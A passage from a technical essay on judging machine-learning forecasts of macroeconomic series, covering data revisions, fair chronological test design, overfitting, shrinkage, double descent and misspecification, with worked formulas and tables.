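Finally, statistical agencies revise their figures, so a test on today's data gives the model numbers that nobody had at the time. Croushore and Stark (2001) built a data set of vintages, which are snapshots of the data as they stood on particular dates, because tests on final, revised data may mislead. The size of the problem is disputed. In another 2001 paper, Croushore and Stark cite 1969 work by Cole in which using preliminary instead of revised data doubled the forecast error. *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* reports that the vintage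 may matter considerably at short horizons and matters less at longer ones. But *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine learning with the Phillips curve (the traditional link between inflation and unemployment), reports that the gap between real-time and revised data was generally small and statistically indistinguishable from zero across 36 comparisons. For inflation, at least, revisions seem to be a smaller problem than random splits.

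Tang's failures are therefore more informative than his successes. His networks had trained on months before and after most test months, while the consensus forecasts came from institutions that had to predict the future. Even with this advantage, the consumer price network was less accurate than the consensus. The producer price, export and exchange rate networks did well with the same advantage, and it is unclear how well they would have done without it.

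### Designing a fair test

A fair test reproduces what a forecaster could have done at the time, so the data must be split chronologically. A test month may share eleven monthly changes with the month before it, because a forecaster would know those changes, but the model must never use data from the month after the test month.

Chi and colleagues re-estimate the model each month on an expanding window, which contains all the data so far. A rolling window keeps a fixed length, say the last ten years, and drops the oldest month whenever it adds a new one. It adapts faster if the economy changes, but contains fewer observations. *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026) uses an expanding window for the exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars, refitting every machine learning model for each of the 18 months from December 2024 to May 2026.

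Using real vintages makes the test stricter. For *MACROCAST* (2026), a forecasting model for 123 US series, each forecast uses only the monthly vintage that was public on the forecast date. Errors are measured against the vintage published about six months after the target month, which avoids both the noisy first releases and revisions made years later. Chi and colleagues use an otherwise careful design but acknowledge that it leaves out revisions and differences in release dates between series.

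The benchmark should include the last value, because even a poor model can have a high R-squared when the series is persistent. In the 0.95 example, a network that explains 88 per cent of the variance one month ahead is less accurate than repeating last month's figure. At longer horizons the benchmark should also include the historical mean, because a year ahead the last value is hardly better than the mean.

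The forecaster should also fix the test period in advance and use it once. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, examined the effect of trying several start dates for the test period and reporting the best result. The statistical test they used should wrongly find an improvement over the benchmark 5 per cent of the time. Trying every split from 10 to 90 per cent of the sample raised that rate to about 15 per cent, and trying only the splits between 80 and 90 per cent still raised it above 10 per cent. An early split, which leaves a longer test period, made false findings less likely and real improvements easier to detect.

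The strictest design is to file forecasts before the outcome exists. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, names this and secret test data as the two ways to eliminate leakage entirely. Both matter most for models pretrained on large collections of series, because *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) shows that these collections can include the test data. But filing forecasts in advance means waiting months for results. Consensus forecasts already meet this standard, because the institutions submit them before the official release.

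None of this creates more data. Tang's consumer price series has 46 months to predict, and holding back the last twelve would leave 34 for the first round of training. The twelve annual rates in the test would be calculated from only 23 monthly changes, and each rate would share eleven of its twelve changes with the next. Two or three unusual months could therefore determine whether a network beat the consensus over that year.

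## Overfitting: learning the noise in the sample

When a model forecasts much worse than it fits, even with a sound score and a chronological split, forecasters usually suspect overfitting. Of all the values the model's weights could take, one set gives the lowest average error over all the data the economy could produce, past and future. The model with these weights is the best member of the model family. Training on a short sample finds a different set, which fits that sample better but forecasts worse on average. Overfitting is the fitted model's average forecast error minus the best member's.

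Even the best member of the family may forecast badly if the family has the wrong form or the inputs contain little information about the future. More careful estimation cannot reduce that part of the error. The gap between in-sample error and forecast error overstates the overfitting because the in-sample error is too low.

### What it costs to estimate the weights

In linear regression, the effect of overfitting can be calculated exactly. Suppose that the target is a weighted sum of k inputs plus noise with variance s. The inputs follow a normal distribution and are independent from one period to the next, and the forecaster estimates the k weights by least squares from T observations. The regression has the right form, so the best possible weights are the true ones, and forecasts made with them have an expected squared error of s.

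Think of the T noise values as a single point in a space with T dimensions. Least squares cancels whatever part of the noise lies in the k dimensions that the inputs span. On average, random noise spreads evenly over all T dimensions, so the regression cancels a share k/T of it:

expected in-sample error = s × (1 − k/T)

The cancelled noise ends up in the weights, where it damages the forecasts. In a new period with inputs x, the forecast misses by that period's own noise, with variance s, and by x times the errors in the weights. If X is the table of past inputs, with T rows and k columns, the second part has variance s × x′(X′X)⁻¹x. For normal inputs this averages s × k/(T − k − 1), as long as T is larger than k + 1:

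expected forecast error = s × (1 + k/(T − k − 1))

The table sets T to 100 and s to 1.

| Inputs (k) | In-sample error | Forecast error | Gap | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.52 | 1.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 5.21 | 5.01 | 4.21 |

With 80 inputs, the forecast error is 26 times the in-sample error, even though in this example the relation is constant and the model has the right form. A forecaster who saw only the two errors might mistakenly conclude that the economy had changed.

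Inputs can be useful even when the forecast is bad. Suppose the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1, so that half of the target's variation is predictable. Predicting the mean gives an error of 2. The regression with 50 inputs does slightly worse, at 2.02, although a forecaster who knew the true weights would have an error of only 1.

Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, turned this point into a correction. They calculate a number L from the inputs and the estimation method alone, without using the target, and show that

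true R² ≥ (out-of-sample R² + L) / (1 + L)

For least squares, L averages k/(T − k − 1), which is 1.02 with 50 inputs. The regression's out-of-sample R² is −0.01, so the formula gives (−0.01 + 1.02)/2.02, or 0.50, the correct predictable share. For US stock returns, Chen and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 20 per cent, although the best machine learning models explain only 1 to 2 per cent of monthly returns. The Treasury bill rate is a more convincing case. They remove the part that its own last value predicts and obtain a bound of 10 per cent for the rest, which their best nonlinear model reached. The result assumes that the noise is independent from period to period, so it doesn't carry over directly to year-on-year rates, whose forecast errors are correlated.

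### Why luck in the sample turns into bad forecasts

The two error formulas are averages over many possible samples. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, studied particular samples and found that any gain a model makes by fitting the noise in its sample comes with an equal expected loss on new data.

His example is the sample mean. Suppose 25 observations are drawn from a distribution with mean 2 and variance 1, and their sample mean is 2.4. Within the sample, the sum of squared errors is 4 lower around 2.4 than around 2 (25 × 0.4²). If the forecaster then predicts 2.4 for 25 new observations, the expected sum is 4 higher than for a forecast of 2. With a sample mean of 2.1, both differences would be 0.25. The actual difference on the new data varies around its expected value, with a standard deviation of 4 when the forecast is 2.4, so there is about a one in six chance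 that 2.4 beats the true mean.

Hansen measures fit by twice the log-likelihood, which for a regression with known noise variance is minus the squared error in units of that variance, apart from a constant. If a model with k parameters has the right form and the two samples are equally long, the estimated parameters' gain in fit over the true parameters averages +k in sample and −k out of sample. Given an in-sample gain of η, the out-of-sample gain is normally distributed with mean −η and variance 4η. The difference of 2k between the averages is the basis of Akaike's information criterion (AIC), a popular rule for choosing between models, which subtracts a penalty for each parameter from the in-sample fit. The penalty corrects for the average gain, but not for how far a particular model's gain happens to be from that average.

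Hansen therefore splits a model's in-sample fit into genuine merit, ordinary noise and "deceptive noise". Genuine merit is how well the best member of the model family performs in general. Ordinary noise is how much better or worse that member fits this sample by chance, which makes models harder to compare but doesn't favour the overfitted ones. Deceptive noise is the extra in-sample fit that the fitted weights gain over the best member, and this gain reverses on new data.

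Choosing the model with the best fit tends to select the one that has fitted the most noise. Hansen calculated the effect for regressions that each use one useless input to predict pure noise, fitted to 100 observations. One such regression has an expected total squared error of 101.0 on 100 new observations, against 100 for the true model. If the forecaster tries 20 of them and keeps the one that fits best, the expected error rises to 104.9. Keeping the one that fits worst gives 100.0. The same problem applies to Tang's networks, because he picked the configuration with the lowest training error.

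Searching through many models is much less likely to turn up a lucky winner on new data than on the data used to fit them. In *Comment*, a 2015 discussion of forecast tests, Hansen and Timmermann simulated 50 observations of pure noise and tried every regression with four inputs from a pool of useless ones. They set a margin over the benchmark that a single regression would reach in sample 5 per cent of the time. With a pool of 25 inputs, the chance that at least one regression reached it in sample was above 70 per cent. Out of sample, the chance reached 5 per cent only with a pool of 20 inputs, which allows 4,845 regressions. Beating a simple model on later data is therefore much stronger evidence for a complex model than beating it in sample.

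Hansen also tested his result on a model of five US interest rates, using monthly data from 1959 to 2008. He estimated it once on the odd months and once on the even months, and evaluated each version on both. Going from two lags to twelve added 250 coefficients. In the odd months, the extra lags raised the log-likelihood by 300 for the version estimated on those months and lowered it by 175 for the version estimated on the even months. Two lags forecast best in both halves, while the AIC chose ten. The odd and even months cover the same decades, so a change in the economy cannot explain the gap in fit.

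His other experiment is harder to interpret. He forecast 131 US series a year ahead, each from its current value and a common factor, and then added whichever of 260 other inputs improved the fit most. For unemployment, the extra input reduced the in-sample error from 1.02 to 0.55 but raised the error after 1994 from 0.26 to 0.56. Across the nine main series, it improved the fit for all nine but made the forecasts worse for seven.

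Overfitting probably doesn't explain all of the unemployment result. With 400 independent monthly observations, the best of 260 useless inputs would reduce the in-sample error by roughly 2 per cent. But year-ahead forecasts overlap, so the data from 1960 to 1994 contain closer to 35 independent observations, and the reduction might then reach a quarter. The actual reduction was almost half. The added input may have had a real relation with unemployment that changed after 1994.

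Hansen's theorem is also limited by its assumption that k stays fixed as the sample grows. It gives a forecast error of s × (1 + k/T), as far above s as the in-sample error is below it. With T = 100, this is 1.05, 1.50 and 1.80 times s for 5, 50 and 80 inputs, whereas the exact errors are 1.05, 2.02 and 5.21 times s. The theorem's estimate is accurate for a small regression but far too low for a large one. When there are nearly as many inputs as observations, the sample hardly covers some combinations of inputs, and a new period that contains them produces a very large error.

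### Shrinkage and effective complexity

Shrinkage reduces overfitting by deliberately making the estimates wrong in a predictable direction. Suppose that a weight has the true value β and that its least-squares estimate is right on average, with sampling variance v. Multiply the estimate by a number c between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of the result is

(1 − c)² × β² + c² × v

The first term is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the estimates over many samples. The second is the variance, the error due to chance variation between samples. If the true weight is about as large as its typical sampling error, so that β² = v, the best choice is c = 0.5, which halves the error. If the true weight is a third of that size, the best choice is c = 0.1, which cuts the error by 90 per cent. Macroeconomic inputs often have small true effects and large sampling errors,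 so shrinkage tends to help a lot.

Ridge regression shrinks all the weights by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of squared weights. In the example with 100 observations and equal signal and noise, suppose the signal is spread evenly over the inputs. The best λ then cuts the forecast error from 2.02 to about 1.41 with 50 inputs, and from 5.21 to about 1.55 with 80. With five inputs it makes almost no difference.

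Bayesian regularisation, the method Tang used, chooses λ from the training data. It assumes that the weights come from a normal distribution around zero with variance w, and that the noise has variance s. The most probable weights, given the data, are the ones that minimise the squared errors plus s/w times the sum of squared weights. So the penalty should be strong when the data are noisy or when the true weights are likely to be small. In a linear setting with many small random weights, Chen and colleagues show that no other method, linear or nonlinear, can forecast better than ridge regression with the right penalty.

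The forecaster knows neither s nor w, so the routine estimates both during training. The procedure, which David MacKay set out in 1992, trains the network with a starting guess for λ and then calculates γ, the effective number of weights. It estimates w as the sum of squared weights divided by γ, and s as the sum of squared errors divided by T − γ. It then updates λ to s/w, trains again and repeats these steps until the estimates settle. It needs no validation sample, which helps when there are only a few dozen months of data.

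The effective number of weights measures how freely the model can follow its sample:

γ = d₁/(d₁ + λ) + d₂/(d₂ + λ) + ...

Each d belongs to one combination of weights and measures how strongly the data determine that combination. A combination adds almost 1 to the total if its d is much larger than λ, and almost nothing if its d is much smaller, because the penalty then holds the combination near zero.

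In a linear model, T observations can determine at most T combinations of the weights, so γ cannot exceed T however many weights there are. The same limit holds for a network under the approximation that the standard routine uses. Tang's consumer price network has 389 weights and his producer price network has 941, but with about 32 training months, γ is at most about 32 for each. The consumer price network was about as flexible as a small regression if its γ was around 5, but could match almost any 32 numbers if its γ was around 30. The number of weights is the same in both cases, which helps explain why it did not predict which of his networks would forecast badly.

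Bayesian regularisation can still fail on a short sample. When γ is close to T, the routine estimates the noise by dividing one very small number by another, so the estimate is unreliable and the penalty may be much too weak. The method also assumes that noise is independent from month to month, but year-on-year rates in neighbouring months share most of their monthly changes, so noise can last for months and look like signal.

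### Forecast loss and complexity in US data

Chi and colleagues measured the effect of shrinkage in neural networks that forecast the change in the US unemployment rate one month ahead. The networks had up to two hidden layers and used 130 monthly US predictors. The researchers varied the design and the penalty and ranked the resulting models on a complexity index from 0 to 1. The index is the variance of a model's fitted values in the initial training sample, divided by the variance those values would have without a penalty. At 0 the model makes the same forecast every month, and at 1 it fits the training data almost perfectly.

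Chi and colleagues forecast the whole range of possible outcomes and report the loss separately for each part of it. For the median forecast, the loss is proportional to the average absolute error. The naive forecast, a constant based on past data, had a loss of 54.0 in the test period from 2000 onwards. The table gives the change from that figure, with standard errors in brackets.

| Complexity | Network | Linear model |
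|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.5 (2.1) | −2.3 (1.9) |
| 0.2 | −3.2 (2.5) | −3.8 (2.5) |
| 0.3 | −1.9 (3.1) | −3.0 (2.8) |
| 0.5 | +1.6 (3.9) | +1.2 (3.5) |
| 0.8 | +9.7 (3.2) | +5.7 (4.1) |
| 1.0 | +27.2 (4.9) | +7.1 (4.2) |

At a complexity of 0.2 the network's loss was about 6 per cent below the naive forecast's, and at 1.0 it was 50 per cent above. Every row uses the same predictors, target and test months, and only the design and the penalty change. Poor inputs or a change in the economy therefore cannot explain the difference, which makes it a relatively clean measure of overfitting.

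The loss at a complexity of 0.2 is only 1.2 standard errors below the naive forecast's, so the improvement could be luck. The evidence for the rise in loss at 1.0 is much stronger, at more than five standard errors.

The results were similar in the validation period, 1980 to 1999. The network's median forecast was best at a complexity of 0.1 in that period and 0.2 in the test period, and the unpenalised network was worse than the naive forecast in both. A forecaster who chose the complexity from the validation results would therefore have avoided the overfitting in later years.

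The inputs were more useful for predicting how much unemployment could rise. For the 95th percentile, a level that the change in unemployment should exceed only one month in twenty, the naive loss was 95.6. At a complexity of 0.2, the network reduced this loss by 27.5, or 29 per cent, with a standard error of 12.3. Without a penalty, its loss was 28.6 higher than the naive loss. Overfitting can therefore make a forecast worse than a constant even when the inputs contain useful information.

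The linear models performed about as well as the networks at low complexity, and their performance fell much less at high complexity. The two versions produced nearly identical forecasts, including for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production.

Chi and colleagues also found that, after the pandemic began, a regression trained on squared errors produced erratic forecasts, while the forecasts of one trained on absolute errors stayed plausible. Squaring gives a few extreme months a very large influence on the weights. Networks trained on mean squared error, like Tang's, have the same weakness.

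### Can an exact fit be harmless?

Since about 2018, machine learning researchers have found many models that fit their training data exactly, noise included, and still predict well. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) quote Box and Jenkins's textbook advice to use as few parameters as possible, and contrast it with the 175 billion parameters of the language model GPT-3. GPT-3 is useful on new text, so the advice is not always right.

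These results reflect a pattern called double descent. As a model grows, its forecast error first falls and then rises, as textbooks describe. The error peaks when there are about as many weights as observations, then falls again. According to *Ridgeless Regression with Random Features* (2022), Advani and colleagues first observed this in networks that read handwritten digits, and Belkin and colleagues then found it in decision trees and regressions on random features.

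Linear regression shows the same pattern. Once there are more inputs than observations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the sample exactly, and the usual rule is to take the set with the smallest sum of squares. Let r be the variance of the signal, and suppose that the inputs are independent and equally important. When k is larger than T + 1, the expected forecast error is

s × [1 + T/(k − T − 1)] + r × (1 − T/k)

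The next table again uses T = 100 and s = r = 1, so predicting the mean gives an error of 2. The signal is the same size in every row, but each row spreads it over more inputs than the row above.

| Inputs (k) | In-sample error, no penalty | Forecast error, no penalty | Forecast error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 1.41 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 5.21 | 1.55 |
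| 95 | 0.05 | 24.75 | 1.60 |
| 105 | 0 | 26.05 | 1.63 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.51 | 1.78 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.01 | 1.95 |

The error falls past the peak because a regression with more inputs can fit the sample with smaller weights, which carry less noise into the forecasts but also less signal. With 1,000 inputs, the regression recovers only a tenth of the signal, and its forecasts are close to the mean.

In this example the second descent only returns the regression to the accuracy of a constant forecast. An exact fit beats the mean here only if r is larger than s × k/(k − T − 1), so the inputs must explain more than half of the target's variance. If r is 4, for instance, the exact fit with 200 inputs has an error of 4.01, against 5 for the mean. The peak disappears with a good ridge penalty, so double descent results partly from using no shrinkage. *The generalization error of random features regression*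 (2019) shows that in nonlinear models both the bias and the variance can grow without limit at the peak, whereas in the linear case only the variance does.

*Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) compares a one-parameter model that multiplies the last value by a constant with very flexible models that reproduce the training data exactly. When there is nothing to predict, so that the best possible forecast is trivial, the flexible models can have a strictly larger expected error.

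Benign overfitting is an exact fit that does almost no damage to forecasts. Suppose that one input with variance 1 carries the whole signal, and add 10,000 useless inputs, each with a variance of 1/10,000. With 100 observations, the exact fit absorbs the noise by spreading it across small weights on the 10,000 useless inputs. In a new period those inputs take new random values and their effects nearly cancel, which adds about 1 per cent of the noise variance to the mean squared forecast error. Estimating the one useful weight adds about another 1 per cent. The in-sample error is zero, while the mean squared forecast error is about 1.02 times the noise variance.

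The useless inputs act as a ridge penalty on the useful one. Bartlett and colleagues worked out the general conditions in 2020. Roughly, the signal must lie in a few high-variance directions of the data, and the low-variance directions, which absorb the noise, must far outnumber the observations.

Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, asked whether US data meet these conditions. Standard data sets have a few strong common factors, and the double-descent curve appears in them, but they have too few series for the weak directions to far outnumber the observations. Carriero and colleagues therefore added synthetic copies of the data, generated from an estimated factor model, and proved that with enough copies the method becomes a form of ridge regression. The method forecast better than a standard factor model for all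 series and horizons, and the gains were larger at longer horizons. They argue that the extra inputs help because they create shrinkage, "not because overparameterization is intrinsically desirable".

### The dispute over the virtue of complexity

The strongest claims for very large models on very small samples come from finance. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that models with more parameters than observations predict US stock returns better than simple ones. In one example, they turn 15 predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio, into 12,000 random features (sines and cosines of random combinations of the predictors) and fit them exactly to the last 12 monthly returns. An investor who followed the forecasts would have earned more than the market's return justified.

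Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, explains this without requiring the model to learn anything about the predictors. When there are more inputs than observations, a regression that fits the data exactly forecasts a weighted average of the outcomes in its training sample, with larger weights on the months whose inputs most resemble today's. The dividend-price ratio moves slowly, so the most similar months in a 12-month window are the latest ones. The forecast is therefore an average of recent returns, and trading on it is a momentum strategy, which buys after the market has risen. The weights also shrink when the predictors are volatile, so the strategy invests less in turbulent times.

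Nagel's momentum strategy, computed with a single line of arithmetic, performed slightly better than the complex model with 12,000 features. After he controlled for this strategy, about two thirds of the complex model's excess return disappeared, and the rest was statistically insignificant. He then altered the returns so that falls tended to follow rises. The complex model still made momentum forecasts and lost money.

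His critique is one of several. In *Is Complexity Virtuous?* (2025), Elmore and Strauss found that the forecasts from the random features, with a heavy penalty, are 97.5 per cent correlated with the average return over the last 12 months. Buncic found that large models lose their advantage if the regression includes a constant and the forecaster averages the forecasts from different random draws before scoring them. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (2026) reports that the complex model does not beat a regression with only a constant. On that account, double descent is real but does not make big models better than small ones.

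Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that these challenges have little bearing on their theory or findings. They argue that Buncic's averaging turns many simple models into one complex model. According to *Virtue of Complexity* (2025), seminar slides that summarise the exchange, they also describe Nagel's momentum strategy as a distillation of the complex model. They respond to his altered returns by saying that a model naturally misses a pattern between predictors and returns if someone changes only the returns. That is a fair point, but it would better explain forecasts with no skill than forecasts that were consistently wrong.

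The two sides also disagree about an experiment with fake predictors. Nagel scrambled the real predictors to remove most of their information about returns but kept their persistence and the timing of their volatility. He got nearly the same performance. According to the slides, the forecasting power disappeared when Kelly and Malamud kept the persistence and the covariances. Both results could be right. If the profits come from investing less in turbulent periods, as Nagel argues, fake predictors would work only if they were volatile at the same times as the real ones.

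### What carries over to macroeconomic samples

Both sides agree that the raw number of weights is a poor guide to overfitting. Kelly and Malamud distinguish nominal from effective complexity, and Nagel shows that the forecast from their 12,000 features is in effect a weighted average of 12 returns. Tang's results also support this.

Nagel's mechanism may matter more for inflation than for stock returns, because an average of recent months forecasts returns poorly but forecasts a slow-moving series like inflation reasonably well. A large network could therefore forecast inflation fairly well while learning nothing from its survey data. Comparing it with a forecast that repeats the last observed value would reveal this.

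Benign overfitting is less likely to help. The consumer price network has 192 input values for about 32 training months, but these inputs are twelve lags of 16 mostly slow-moving series. Many are nearly copies of one another, so they provide far fewer than 192 independent weak directions to absorb the noise. Chi and colleagues' largest networks have about 1,100 weights, more than the 240 months in their first training sample, and an almost perfect fit still made their forecasts much worse.

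The harm also depends on how much noise there is to fit. In the regression formulas, overfitting is proportional to s, so an exact fit does little harm when the inputs predict the target almost perfectly. Tang's producer price and exchange rate networks fitted their samples as closely as the consumer price network did but forecast well, perhaps because their inputs left much less noise to fit.

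## Misspecification: the wrong form, or an economy that has changed

Whereas overfitting measures how far a fitted model falls short of the best member of its family, misspecification measures how far that best member falls short of the true relation. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, separate the two by writing a forecast error as a sum:

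outcome − forecast = (g* − g) + (g − ĝ) + e

Here g* is the true relation between the inputs and the target, g is the forecaster's chosen form with its best possible weights, ĝ is the fitted model, and e is noise. The approximation error is g* − g, and the estimation error is g − ĝ. More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error.

A model has a large approximation error if its functional form is wrong, if it leaves out variables or lags the forecaster could have used, or if it treats a changing relation as constant.

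The first kind of misspecification is the wrong functional form. Suppose that an input x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the target is x + 0.5(x² − 1) plus noise with variance 1. The best straight-line forecast is x. It misses the curved part, which has a variance of 0.5, so its mean squared error is 1.5 instead of 1, however long the sample is.

Missing lags usually cost less. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović describes monthly US inflation from 1960 to 2020 with an ARMA(1,1) model, an autoregression that also includes last month's shock:

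inflation = 0.49 + 0.86 × last month's inflation + shock − 0.44 × last month's shock

If this equation is right, a regression on last month's inflation alone has a mean squared error about 8 per cent above the minimum, because that month's shock cannot be worked out from one month's figure. Adding a second lag cuts the excess to about 1.4 per cent, and further lags remove nearly all of it. Tang's monthly networks use twelve lags, so they probably lose little accuracy for this reason.

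Missing variables are a more plausible fault in his consumer price network, which had no food price series. Adding a published one would correct that misspecification. If no series available in time could predict the next change in food prices, the problem would be limited information.

### What the approximation theorem guarantees

A neural network can have the wrong form if the forecaster fixes its number of hidden units in advance. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance, however small, a network with enough hidden units and suitable weights stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. The number of units required depends on the function and the tolerance, so a network of fixed size may have too few.

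Tang usually used two hidden units. His consumer price network has 192 input values, which can affect the forecast only through two weighted sums, one for each hidden unit. If demand, import costs and food supply each had their own nonlinear effect on inflation, two units could not represent all three exactly. Even with a single input, the output of a two-unit network can change direction at most twice, because its slope is the sum of two bell-shaped curves, which can cancel at no more than two points. For example, the output can rise, fall and rise again, but cannot then fall a second time.

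A tanh unit with very small input weights is almost linear, so one unit can imitate a linear regression on the same inputs. The best two-unit network should therefore be at least about as accurate as the best linear model. But the imitation needs a large output weight to offset the small input weights, and shrinkage discourages large weights.

A close fit over a bounded region doesn't ensure accurate forecasts outside it. Suppose that the true relation is y = x, that the training data run from −1 to 1, and that the fitted network is 5 × tanh(x/5). Inside the training range, the network's error is never more than about 0.013. At x = 3 it gives 2.69, and at x = 10 it gives 4.82, because tanh flattens out and the forecast can never exceed 5. The forecaster couldn't detect this problem from the training data, since other networks that fit equally well inside the range behave quite differently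 outside it.

Forecasts of the peak in US inflation show a similar pattern. Annual inflation reached 8.98 per cent in March 2022. *Forecasting in the Fog* compares the forecasts that several models would have made three months earlier, all of which were too low. Repeating the last value missed by 0.42 percentage points, a linear autoregression by 0.73, and support vector regression, a flexible nonlinear method, by 2.53. Support vector regression's large miss could come from its predictions flattening at the edge of the data or from heavy shrinkage towards the mean, and the comparison covers only one month.

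Adding hidden units reduces the approximation error but gives the network more freedom to fit noise. In *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Swanson and White (1995) cite the theorem as a possible reason for the success of neural networks. But they decline to fit a network with five hidden units by plain least squares, because it would typically have more parameters than observations and would fit almost perfectly, "with disastrous performance out-of-sample".

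The theorem does not help with the other two faults either. It concerns functions of the inputs the forecaster supplies, so it cannot make up for a missing variable. It also concerns one fixed function. If the relation between surveys and inflation changes in 2021, a network with any number of units can at best learn some average of the old and new relations, unless an input distinguishes the two periods.

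### Do linear models miss much?

Economists have run forecasting contests between linear and nonlinear models since the 1990s, and for most of that time the margins have been small. If economic relations were strongly nonlinear, linear models would lose by a wide margin.

Swanson and White forecast nine US series, including unemployment, industrial production and corporate profits, one quarter and one year ahead. They collected the figures as first published from old issues of a government journal, so their models did not use later revisions. They re-estimated every model each quarter on a rolling window of 10 to 19 years, and tested the forecasts on 45 quarters from 1982 to 1993. To keep the networks small, they added inputs and hidden units one at a time and stopped when a penalised measure of in-sample fit no longer improved. This procedure could produce a network with no hidden units.

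Linear models that used several series and reselected their inputs each quarter often forecast better than the networks, and often better than the professional forecasters. But the networks were chosen by in-sample fit, which Swanson and White found to be a poor guide to which model would forecast best. The comparison therefore does not show how well a network chosen on validation data would have forecast.

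A few years later Stock and Watson, in *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, ran a much larger comparison, with 49 methods and 215 monthly US series. Each method forecast a series using only that series' own past values. For most series the forecasts ran from 1973 to 1996, and they re-estimated the models every month. The table gives the mean squared error of five methods, averaged over all the series, as a ratio to that of a four-lag autoregression. The networks have three lags and two hidden units, plus a linear part.

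| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicting the level | 1.03 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| Network predicting the change | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Autoregression predicting the change | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Last value | 1.76 | 2.14 | 1.83 |
| Average of all 49 forecasts | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The networks did best one month ahead, where some kind of network was the most accurate method for 40 per cent of the series, but the gain in accuracy was tiny. Whether the network predicted the level or the change mattered much more than whether the model was linear. Many economic series drift without returning to a fixed mean. A network that predicts levels has to learn this from the data, while one that predicts changes starts from the last value.

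The average of all 49 forecasts beat the benchmark at every horizon. We would expect this if each model were wrong in its own way, because their errors would partly cancel. But averaging also reduces errors from estimating weights on short samples. The average of the nonlinear forecasts alone was slightly better than the average of the linear ones, at 0.94 against 0.98 one month ahead and 0.88 against 0.90 a year ahead, so the nonlinear models captured something the linear ones missed.

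These results depend on a safeguard. Whenever a model predicted a larger change than the series had ever shown, Stock and Watson replaced the forecast with the last observed value, as a sensible human forecaster might. Without this rule, the nonlinear models sometimes made errors ten times too large, and autoregressions were the best single models at every horizon.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues reported more favourable results for nonlinearity in 2020. They measured what each ingredient of machine learning adds by changing one feature at a time in an autoregression and a factor model, which summarises many series in a few common components. They compared out-of-sample R² with and without each feature for five monthly US series at five horizons over almost 40 years. Replacing the linear function with a nonlinear one improved the forecasts of all five series, especially at long horizons.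 The nonlinear methods were two alternatives to neural networks: random forests, which average many decision trees, and kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to nonlinear transformations of the inputs.

The gains were largest when economic uncertainty was high, when credit was tight and when a housing bubble burst. This may explain why earlier contests showed little gain. If the economy behaves almost linearly in ordinary years, a linear model loses accuracy mainly in the few crisis years, and averaging over a long test period hides the loss. It also suggests that a network must be trained on past crises to learn how they differ from ordinary years. A sample of 58 months from 2015 to 2020 is unlikely to contain any.

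More recently, Chi and colleagues found in 2025 that nonlinearity added little, and Goulet Coulombe argued in 2026 that linear dynamics dominate most macroeconomic forecasting problems. His method builds a forecast in small steps. At each step it fits both a small decision tree and a linear term in a single input, then keeps whichever predicts better on observations that neither was fitted to. The forecast is therefore the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, which he can examine separately.

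From 2007 to 2019, the method's typical error in forecasting one quarter ahead was 33 per cent below that of an autoregression for unemployment and 12 per cent below for industrial production. Most of the gain came from the linear part. For example, new claims for unemployment benefit predict the unemployment rate almost mechanically, and a straight line captures this with one coefficient, whereas a decision tree needs many splits. The nonlinear part also helped forecast unemployment, which tends to rise faster than it falls, and it helped more at longer horizons.

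Goulet Coulombe and his earlier co-authors can both be right. A nonlinear correction can help a model that already has a good linear core, but a nonlinear model that must learn the linear core from 250 observations uses up much of its data doing so. A standard NARX network has no separate linear part.

### A wrong model and a changed economy

A model with the wrong form can be equally wrong in every period, while a change in the economy produces a different pattern of errors. The next table shows the mean squared error of a linear model in several situations. The noise has a variance of 1, the model has one input with a variance of 1, and the estimation sample is so long that overfitting is negligible. In the "curved relation" rows, the target is again x + 0.5(x² − 1) plus noise. In the other rows, it is x plus noise, apart from the fault named in the row.

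| Situation | Error in the estimation sample | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model, nothing changes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Curved relation | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Second, independent input with coefficient 0.5 left out | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Coefficient on the input falls from 1 to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Average level of the target rises by 1.5 | 1.00 | 3.25 |
| Curved relation, and the input's variance rises from 1 to 4 | 1.50 | 11.25 |

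A wrong functional form or a missing input raises the error by the same amount in the estimation and forecast periods, because the model has the same flaw in both. After a structural break, a lasting change in the relation between inputs and target, the model still fits the data up to the break as well as before, but its forecasts fail from then on.

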